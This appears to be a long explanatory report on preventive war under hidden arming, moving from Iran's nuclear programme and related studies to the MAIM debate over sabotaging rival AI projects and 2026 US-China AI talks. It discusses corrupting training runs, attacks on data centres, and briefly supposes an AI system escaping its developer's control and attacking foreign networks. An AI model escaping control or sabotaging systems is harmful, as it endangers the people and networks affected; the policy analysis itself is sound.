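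Governments disagreed about whether Iran meant to take that last step. The American director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said in June that Iran had secretly begun to do so.

Coe and Vaynman pointed out that turning nuclear material into a weapon is much easier to hide than producing the material. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for building technical ability under cover of a legal civilian programme while putting off the decision to make a weapon.

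Hedging does not fit the basic model well, because in that model the target either arms or does not. A hedging state can do most of the work in view of inspectors and needs to hide only the last step. The value of p for that step depends on how long it takes. If Iran could finish a weapon before inspectors noticed and governments reacted, accurate measurements of its uranium would do little to reassure Israel.

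The strikes damaged the plants but also made the uranium harder to track. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and in November the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the declared material at the attacked sites. Governments had to guess at the size and location of a stock that inspectors had previously measured, and they were no surer of Iran's intentions.

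Iran's progress alone does not explain why the attack came in 2025. Bas and Coe cite sources suggesting that, from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of success. The American estimate then moved to 2010 at the earliest. They assume that one or both governments seriously considered an attack in 2003 and 2005. Over the next two decades, sabotage, sanctions and the nuclear agreement of 2015 affected the programme's pace. By June 2025 Iran had far more highly enriched uranium, but attacking it had also become less dangerous because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. The larger stockpile and the reduced danger both made an attack more attractive, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more.

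### When attacks come, and against whom

Bas and Coe tested their theory on 22 episodes of nuclear development. They counted a programme as nearing success if the early end of American intelligence's most likely range for when it would succeed was four years away or less. They mostly used the American estimates for other potential attackers too, because they had no comparable series from those countries.

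Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports the results for 219 cases, which are presumably years within the episodes. In peacetime, a preventive attack occurred in about 6 percent of cases when the nuclear programme seemed close to success and in 1.9 percent when success seemed far off. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

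The figures for actual attacks are based on very few events, probably no more than 13 (six percent of 219). Bas and Coe's coding treats Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as far from success. If Israel privately thought either was closer, the true pattern would be stronger than the one they found, but a few errors in the other direction could erase it. The result for serious consideration of an attack is more convincing because the difference is much larger.

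The coding also required judgment. Bas and Coe leave out the American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they regard as punishment. They include the invasion of 2003, although Iraq had no active nuclear programme by then. They also divide Iraq's and Iran's programmes into three episodes each, so the 22 episodes are not fully independent. They report that dropping their tentative additions for Libya and Iran after 2000 does not materially change the results.

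Earlier, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, asked which nuclear programmes become targets. They collected all cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They estimated that states were more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

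The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the historical judgments behind the data.

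In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the idea that fear of retaliation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. They find that states accept substantial costs if they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. This counts against Debs and Monteiro's argument that a high cost of war protected North Korea. But a rival with a strong army may be both more dangerous to attack (a higher C) and more frightening with a bomb (a higher E). If so, and if the statistics measure the threat poorly, retaliation may appear to make no difference even when it does.

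Bas and Coe find that intelligence estimates and a programme's progress explain most outcomes, which they describe as contrary to previous studies. But the results are compatible, because past conflict may determine which states would ever consider an attack, and the programme's progress may determine when they do.

Neither study measures how likely a rival was to detect a programme. Bas and Coe record what American intelligence believed, which could be wrong, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's three main factors concern hostility. These data therefore provide a good deal of evidence about E, some about C, and very little about p.

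### How often intelligence agencies misjudge programmes

Studies of intelligence come closer to measuring p. *Misunderestimation* (2006) finds that the United States overestimated the progress of some nuclear programmes and underestimated that of others. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* scores assessments by country and examines several explanations for an improvement over time. If agencies learn from their record, that partly answers the objection that governments face too few cases to learn how often rivals arm.

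*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. India eventually built nuclear weapons, and Argentina probably never intended to. The study includes only complete assessments that intelligence services or other government bodies prepared for senior decision-makers, and scores them against what historians now know about each programme.

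British assessments of India erred in both directions. In 1965 the Joint Intelligence Committee thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which was too short. In 1969 it thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme in the next five years, barring a major Chinese threat, and promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India exploded a device in May 1974, less than five years later, and the committee gave no such warning. It had partly hedged its 1969 forecast by adding that India could prepare only a demonstration at short notice and probably conceal it. In December 1973 it correctly said that India might develop nuclear explosives for officially peaceful purposes.

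The three countries' agencies exaggerated mainly when they expected an arms race, in which one country's programme would provoke another's. This pattern is dangerous for a deterrer, because false alarms would be most common when a region was already tense. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, false alarms can occur, but intelligence is equally accurate whatever the deterrer expects.

More information about a country's intentions did not by itself make the assessments more accurate, so a government might spend more on spying without raising p. A target's attitude to non-proliferation agreements was a better clue to its plans, although India and Argentina both disliked those agreements and made different choices. The study covers only two target countries, which is too few to estimate a general error rate.

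### Programmes that leave no trace

The cases that matter most to the theory are the most poorly recorded in historical data. If good detection deters a government from starting a weapons programme, historians have no programme to count. They also cannot count a programme that was never found because detection was so poor.

The basic model illustrates the size of the problem. At p = 0.6, a researcher who collected only real programmes would find that 90 percent of them were attacked, but would miss every mistaken war, and these are more than half of all the wars. At p = 0.9, nobody arms, so the researcher would have no cases.

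Adding suspected programmes would include some of the mistaken wars, but would still leave out the targets that nobody suspected because they never started a programme. A list of every state technically able to build a bomb would include those targets. But most states on that list have no rival that would attack them, and many do not want a bomb, so their restraint may have nothing to do with fear of detection.

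Sudden improvements in detection offer a better test. Allison and Herzog describe several, including the first American spy satellites and the wider inspection rights that the IAEA acquired after its failure in Iraq. Researchers could ask whether states that faced a serious threat of attack abandoned weapons plans, or became less likely to begin them, once a rival could detect more of what they were doing. The satellites are more promising because the target could not refuse them. The wider inspection rights apply only where a government consents, and governments with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse.

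Even then, researchers would need records of plans that governments shelved and evidence of why they shelved them. A rise in known programmes after an improvement would also be hard to interpret, because below the threshold the basic model predicts both more arming and fewer missed programmes.

### Experiments on power shifts

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the shift in power and the cost of fighting, and observe the people who choose not to act. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's version of the commitment problem with student volunteers who played for money.

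In each period, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B refused, both lost 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for as long as the game continued. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on, and both players knew this. The game had a 30 percent chance of continuing after each period in one version and a 70 percent chance in the other. Thirty-six people played each version.

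With a 30 percent chance of continuing, A should offer 0.73 at the start and B should accept. With a 70 percent chance, B stands to lose so much from A's later strength that B should refuse even the whole prize.

Once players had some experience, B refused 51 percent of first offers in the short game and 63 percent in the long one. By the test Tingley used, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Players almost always refused offers below half the prize in both games. When Tingley excluded those offers, the refusal rates were 45 and 61 percent, and the difference was statistically significant.

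The effect has the predicted direction but is far smaller than the theory implies, partly because A offered too little in the short game. The average offer was 0.63 even among experienced players, so many refusals were sensible. In the long game, B accepted more than a third of first offers, even though refusing would have earned B more on average.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (*Preventive wars*, 2023) used a two-stage game in which power shifts between the stages. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make binding commitments. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced war. High fighting costs almost eliminated it, as long as the rising player's first offer was generous enough.

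Their finding on repetition can be reconciled with Tingley's because repeated play can work in two ways. In Tingley's game, a longer future makes a single permanent shift in power more harmful to B. If people replay the whole conflict, the rising player has a chance to earn a reputation for restraint.

These experiments support Fearon's account of what people do when they can see a shift in power coming. They do not test Debs and Monteiro's addition, because the rising player does not decide in secret whether to become stronger. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) also randomly assigned the conditions for a commitment problem. Dong and Huang (2026) registered a newer design, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, in which the declining player can slow the rival's growth with sanctions. Its four treatments vary economic integration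 and the availability of sanctions, but not what the players can observe.

An earlier experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) comes closest to hidden arming. Players could stock weapons and strike each other, and deterrence was stronger when they could not see each other's stocks. A likely reason is that attacking an opponent who might be armed is risky. The experiment concerns fear of weapons that may already exist, whereas the deterrer in Debs and Monteiro's model fears weapons that may arrive later.

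No experiment described here combines a secret investment, a delay before it pays off, and a rival who can attack during the delay. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. With the costs and gains from the earlier example, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 should increase arming from 38 to 56 percent. A standard calculation suggests that about 130 independent decisions at each level of p would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this change. If arming fell instead, the model would be wrong about how people respond to better detection, at least for volunteers playing for small sums.

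## The dispute over sabotaging a rival's hidden AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Advocates of racing to build it expected the race to lead to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and thought the first state to have superintelligence would dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman argued in reply, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), that anyone who believes this should also expect China or Russia to consider attacking the project before it succeeds.

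Katzke and Futerman saw three conditions under which the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have less reason to race. Second, its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety. Third, the United States might hide its progress (hidden arming), but Katzke and Futerman doubted that this would work because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

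### The case for MAIM

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They argue that the superpowers can already deter each other from bidding for AI dominance, because each could sabotage the other's project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

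*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state in control might use it to invent a cyberweapon that could destroy another country's infrastructure, or to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. A state that lost control might endanger everyone. According to the paper, the decisive lead would probably come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

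A state that feared such a lead could respond in steps, beginning with espionage. Its hackers or recruited insiders could then secretly corrupt the model or its training data, so that an expensive training run produced a disappointing system. The paper compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If secret sabotage failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

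Their confidence depends on large AI projects being easy to find and hard to protect. Satellites could spot a huge compound in the American desert. They say an intruder could spy on most AI companies with just one undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. No current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get at it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

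This confidence fits poorly with the strategy's case against a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a halt partly because nobody could verify it, so each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. But a government that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a treaty will also struggle to tell which data centre to attack. They answer that the threat of sabotage, unlike an unenforced treaty, gives states the leverage to demand inspections. That may be true, but deterrence then depends on inspections that the two sides have yet to agree to.

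### Target and deterrer when both sides race

In the basic model, one state may be arming and the other decides whether to attack. In an AI race, each government has both roles, because it may be attacked over its own project while trying to deter its rival's. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China must decide whether to attack. He adds that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia might have more reason than China to attack because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

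Both sides already train AI models for business and for their armed forces, so "arming" here has to mean trying to gain a lead so large that the rival could not recover. The decision may also be made by a company, whose own government may not know exactly what the company is doing.

The effect of arming, E, is what that lead would be worth in later bargaining. It depends on the gap between the two sides rather than the capability of the leader's AI. If the follower can copy the leader's methods or steal its models within months, E may be small. Bas and Coe found the same for other short-lived leads.

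In the basic model, the deterrer loses exactly what the target gains. A runaway AI system would harm the deterrer without benefiting the target, so the danger of losing control makes E different for the two sides. Suppose this danger doubles the deterrer's expected loss from 0.5 to 1, while the target discounts the danger and still expects to gain 0.5. This has the same effect as halving the cost of an attack did in the earlier example. Targets arm less often, but a larger share of the wars are mistaken. If the target also took the danger seriously, it would expect to gain less from arming and would be easier to deter.

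The cost of arming, k, is what a secret bid costs beyond what the state or its companies would spend on AI anyway. If an existing commercial data centre could host the work, k might be little more than some lost revenue. With k at 0.01 instead of 0.05 and E at 0.5, the detection probability would have to reach 0.98 for the threat of attack to prevent a bid. If secrecy required a new underground site, k would be far larger, and a lower detection probability would be enough.

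The detection probability, p, is the chance that the deterrer learns what its rival's chips are doing while it still has time to act. Knowing where the chips are is not enough, just as Israel could not tell from measurements of Iran's uranium whether Iran would make a bomb. The cost of preventive war, C, includes the direct damage from sabotage and the risk that it leads to a wider war.

MAIM also depends on s, the chance that an attack stops the programme. If the deterrer attacks only on clear evidence, the target stays unarmed when

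(1 − ps)E ≤ k.

With E at 0.5 and k at 0.05, the product of p and s must be at least 0.9 for the threat to deter the target from arming. The threat barely succeeds if both are 0.95, but if both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the target arms. Detection and sabotage must both be very reliable, unless the target loses much more than k when its bid fails.

### Missed projects and false alarms

Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China are likely to misread each other. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or American spies might miss a powerful new Chinese method for designing models, and the United States would learn of China's lead too late.

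Arnold's main reason is that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much, and they are harder to see. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had on their leading models. It surprised senior officials and many American AI companies.

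The episode shows that counting chips can mislead. It is weaker evidence that a rival could secretly gain a decisive lead, because DeepSeek published its model and was catching up rather than taking the lead. Delaney thinks a sudden jump could catch China off guard, but that such a jump would be surprising given how steady AI progress has been.

The problem is worse because a breakthrough might come faster than governments can gather evidence and respond. They would also have many places to watch. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American companies were developing leading models, often at several sites. He expected China to spy on these companies more easily than the United States could spy on Chinese ones, which have close ties to their government.

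Spying can also add to the danger it is meant to reduce. Information about how close a rival is to superintelligence may help a government get there first, so the rival has reason to treat all espionage as theft. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. AI Frontiers also describes the risk that each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first, which would make the motive pre-emptive rather than preventive.

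Unlike the basic model, Jelnov and colleagues' model allows for false alarms. In it, the deterrer often attacks unarmed targets unless its intelligence is very good. Sabotaging an AI project because of a false alarm might do less damage than a mistaken invasion, for instance if it ruined a training run for a commercial chatbot. But the victim might not know that the attack was a mistake or that it was over.

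### Three claims that all have to hold

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first is that China expects to lose its government or its status as a great power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). The second is that China acts on that fear with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent). The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development in this way.

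His first reason for doubting the Chinese reaction is that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Even excellent spies could report only what American companies had built, and it is harder to predict what an unprecedented technology would do. China might also expect its nuclear weapons to protect it, since an attack that disabled most of them could still leave dozens of warheads, enough to make trying to dominate China very dangerous.

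If China did believe in the threat, it would face the commitment problem. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but would find that promise hard to keep once it had a decisive advantage. Delaney suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI models by instructing them never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. The proposal is unusual because in the standard models of war, nothing can bind a state's future choices. China would still need to verify that the AI models had these instructions and would obey them, which is harder than counting chips.

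A weaker assumption is that the United States might be able to defeat China but still prefer trade and rapid growth to a confrontation that put some American cities at risk. In that case E would be smaller than the military gap suggests, and China would have less reason to attack.

Whether the United States would back down depends partly on what China does with its own AI projects. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, the United States would probably see the attacks as a bid for dominance and escalate. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI development. The two governments could then agree to slow down together, though each would need to verify that the other had done so.

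Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that a unilateral American bid would provoke effective attacks. If we use this figure in place of ps and keep E at 0.5, the United States could still expect to gain 0.29 from a bid. The threat of attack alone would deter the United States only if the bid cost at least that much, or if the attacks did a good deal of other damage. This is only a rough guide, because the probabilities reflect Delaney's own uncertainty, not the odds an American president would assign.

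The probabilities also depend on what each side expects the other to do. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and that a United States convinced of China's resolve might do best not to race, at least not visibly. A threat of attack may therefore encourage a country to race in secret.

### Sabotage and nuclear retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can see it coming and identify who launched it. Enough of the victim's own weapons would survive to make retaliation devastating. Both sides know this, and the weapons do not launch themselves. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development lacks, or may lack, most of these features.

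Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens a state that uses its weapons, MAIM threatens a state that tries to acquire an advantage. It is therefore closer to Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor than to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The threat also has to work earlier, when the state making it is less certain what it faces.

Much of the disagreement concerns where a government would draw the line. If the United States approached superintelligence in small steps, China might never find one step alarming enough to justify an attack. Suppose the total shift is worth 0.5 but arrives in ten steps of 0.05, and attacking means losing 0.1. No single step is then worth an attack. A far-sighted government would consider the whole sequence, but it could always decide that it still had time to act after the next step. Gradual progress might still be peaceful, since in Powell's theory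 two states can adjust their bargain as power slowly shifts. But that peace would come from accommodating the leader, and MAIM would have failed to stop the leader's progress.

A commenter who writes as a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied beneath the essay that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be at least one recognisable line. In the commenter's view, this research would probably take months, and a rival could detect and disrupt it. Delaney, writing alone, adds that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably send more if it were sure that none would be shot down.

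The threat of sabotage may not be credible, because an attack on American data centres could bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack might also fail, since developers could rebuild, move a training run to another site or spread it across several.

The next table uses invented values to show how these two problems interact. An attack is worthwhile if the chance that the rival has a hidden project, multiplied by s and E, exceeds C.

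| Form of attack | Chance it stops the project (s) | Expected cost (C) | Suspicion needed if E is 0.5 | Suspicion needed if E is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly corrupting a training run | 0.3 | 0.02 | 13% | 7% |
| Open cyberattack on power or cooling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 20% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 0.9 | 0.6 | never worthwhile | 67% |

With E at 0.5, the deterrer would sabotage a training run on slight suspicion. But this threat would hardly deter the target, which could expect to gain 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from a bid costing 0.05 even if detection were certain. A missile strike would be effective enough to deter the target, but the deterrer would not carry one out. The most believable threats are therefore too weak to deter, unless the deterrer can repeat them. Seven secret sabotage attempts, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success, would have a 92 percent chance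 of stopping the project. The response window matters so much to MAIM because a project that took a year to succeed might give the deterrer time for seven attempts, while a sudden breakthrough might allow only one. Later attempts might also be less likely to work, because the target would learn from each attack it discovered.

Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that the target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough for an attacker to pass off sabotage as bad luck. A target that does not know it was sabotaged has no reason to change its plans and may try again with more chips. It might also blame a rival for a run that failed on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want both sides to make their readiness to attack widely known, though neither side can announce an attack without giving up its secrecy.

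### Making projects visible and vulnerable on purpose

Defenders of MAIM can answer many of these objections by arguing that governments can choose how visible and vulnerable their AI projects are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They propose agreements not to fortify data centres, clear statements of how each side would escalate, inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and joint off-switches.

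Delaney lists what governments might do if they preferred MAIM to an American race. They could build data centres away from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They could also choose less than the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. In the model's terms, weaker security raises both p and s.

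It also makes theft easier, which is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want strict security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A developer might try to keep criminals out while leaving itself open to a rival state's spies, but the flaws that let spies in can let others in too. But the commenter on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney suggests that theft by the rival itself could count as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. A rival that could always steal the leader's latest model would have little to fear from the leader's progress, unless it lacked the chips to use the stolen model.

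An inspector who checks for cheating may also learn how to attack, a problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems could examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility complies, without revealing secrets to people. They describe this idea as speculative. The arrangement would require both governments to trust the inspecting system, which would be a tempting target for sabotage.

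Inspection would be easier if a bid for superintelligence looked different from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman think it would, and that it would remain separate from the rest of the economy, as in the cases where verification has worked best. That is plausible for a single national project at a remote site, but it seems less plausible if a company makes the bid with the same chips that serve its customers.

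Even if they work, more precise cyberweapons and remote data centres would raise the share of attacks that hit innocent targets, because they make an attack less damaging and so lower C. If governments made sabotage easier without improving detection, they could expect to stop more commercial projects by mistake.

### Would anyone attack at all?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still only a possibility, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over something as apparently harmless as the training of software.

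The nuclear point has the best historical support. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked their nuclear programmes or suspected programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not. Secret cyberattacks are easier to imagine, and Delaney regards them as already normal between states, unlike missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects.

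Rendall and colleagues offer counterarguments to their own doubts. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Competition over AI could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

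The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect comparison because President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles and knew what he was demanding that the Soviet Union remove. A president who suspected a secret AI project might have no comparable evidence to show allies or the public.

A government that thinks E is small will not attack, but this peace is also fragile because the government could change its mind quickly. American leaders did so about Iraq after September 2001, although Iraq's weapons programmes had not changed. If a government changed its mind only after a rival had made a startling advance, it would have to make its first serious decisions about sabotage when it had the least time.

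A wargame offers some evidence of how people might act if they did believe in the threat. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which simulated AI races regularly ended with the lagging states turning to direct military conflict. According to the paper, these states could see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence if no treaty protected their independence. The result shows that players who accept this premise find force a natural response. It is weaker evidence about real leaders, who may not accept the premise and would have to live with the consequences of a war.

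### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but on terms much narrower than MAIM would require. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government promised the next exchange by November 2026, and the Chinese government promised it in November.

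On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

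Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add new restrictions, announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

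An incident channel could prevent some dangerous mistakes. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign networks, a quick warning might persuade the other government that the attack was not deliberate. Both sides would gain from that, so each would have reason to tell the truth. But a state hiding a bid for dominance would have no reason to be truthful about it. Fearon's argument about costless announcements applies here, since a government would deny having a secret project whether or not it had one.

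The other measures announced so far have a similar limit. Exchanging testing methods would not show either side what the other's unreleased models can do. A rule requiring human approval of military action restricts how states use AI, while MAIM concerns who develops it and how quickly.

It is also unclear how seriously either leader takes the danger of a decisive AI lead. The Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence", and Trump said in November that it "may be too super". But the administration uses the term for AI in general, so using it doesn't show that officials expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything.

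On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, AsiaOne reported. The restrictions may make a Chinese bid for dominance slower and more expensive, but they also make it harder for China to catch up with an American bid. Delaney considers China's confidence that it can catch up one of the main reasons it might never need to attack.

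## Formal models of AI rivals who cannot see each other's progress

Several papers from 2026 apply game theory to rival AI developers, which may be states or companies. In each paper, the players lack a different piece of information: what a leader intends to do with its power, whether a rival is secretly breaking a pause, whether a competitor has stopped racing, or how good a competitor's unreleased models are.

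### A leader that wants to seem harmless

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a leader that is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. They have the United States in mind. The rival knows the advantage is coming, but not whether the leader is restrained and would leave other states alone, or aggressive and would threaten their survival. The leader sends a signal, and the rival either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to abuse it.

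This model has a hidden type (whether the leader is aggressive) rather than a hidden action, because everyone can see the investment. The paper gives no numerical estimates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 from war, the rival would lose 0.5 from being dominated, and an aggressive leader would gain 0.5 from dominating it. If there is no signal, the rival attacks when it thinks the leader is more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive (0.1/0.5). Debs and Monteiro's threshold, C/E, has the same form, but in their model the uncertainty is about a secret programme.

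The leader might try to reassure its rival with a gesture that requires a sacrifice. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 0.1, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 0.6, because avoiding war saves it that 0.1 and also lets it go on to gain 0.5. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any gesture a restrained leader would make. The same is true of sacrifices that come later but are unavoidable, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Sacrifices can prove a state's resolve because a less determined state would avoid them, but here the more dangerous state would sacrifice more.

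A penalty that applies only if the leader abuses its advantage can work. An aggressive leader holds back if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from abuse, here 0.5. Both types of leader would accept such a penalty, so the rival still can't tell them apart, but it no longer needs to because neither type would abuse its advantage. If the penalty were only 0.4, an aggressive leader would accept it, wait until it had the advantage, abuse it and still come out 0.1 ahead.

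Under narrower conditions, a penalty can also reveal the leader's type. The penalty must be at least the gain from domination plus the loss from a war, a total of 0.6 in the example. An aggressive leader must also think that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as war, perhaps because the rival might later build equally powerful AI. If both conditions hold, such a leader refuses the penalty, which reveals its type, but the rival always responds by attacking.

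Penalties this large are hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think a more promising option is for the leader to hand over a deposit, which it would lose if it broke its promise. But a country that AI had made very rich might not miss the money, or might take it back by force. They suggest using things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, and letting whoever holds the deposit destroy it as soon as the leader attacks.

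A restrained leader may also become aggressive before the advantage arrives. The rival in the example waits only if the chance of this is at most 20 percent. Patell and Guest treat this as a problem for penalties too, but a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader would also stop one that became aggressive later. The main danger is that a later leader will value domination more than anyone expected when the two sides agreed on the penalty.

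Reassuring a rival may be easier in practice than in the formal model, where the decisive advantage is certain. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible at all, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first. The rival could wait even if it thought the United States was 80 percent likely to abuse the advantage, because the overall risk of abuse would be 20 percent.

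Building the promise into the AI systems themselves, as Delaney also suggested, would provide the most complete reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that the rival would then have to make sure there were no systems it did not know about, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. A promise about intentions would therefore depend on the rival's ability to detect hidden arming.

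### A pause that either side can break in secret

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models hidden arming between two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. Either can secretly resume capability work. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower breaks the pause, the response window is the time it needs to overtake the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The example sets this restart time at zero.

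The follower needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped, and Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months. Much of the follower's progress comes from the spread of the leader's knowledge, which closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely more on its own slower research.

This time shrinks even if both countries keep their promise, because they keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that begins in month 24 starts with the same AI as one that begins on the first day, but has four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. Anyone who compared the two countries' AI would still see the same gap as before.

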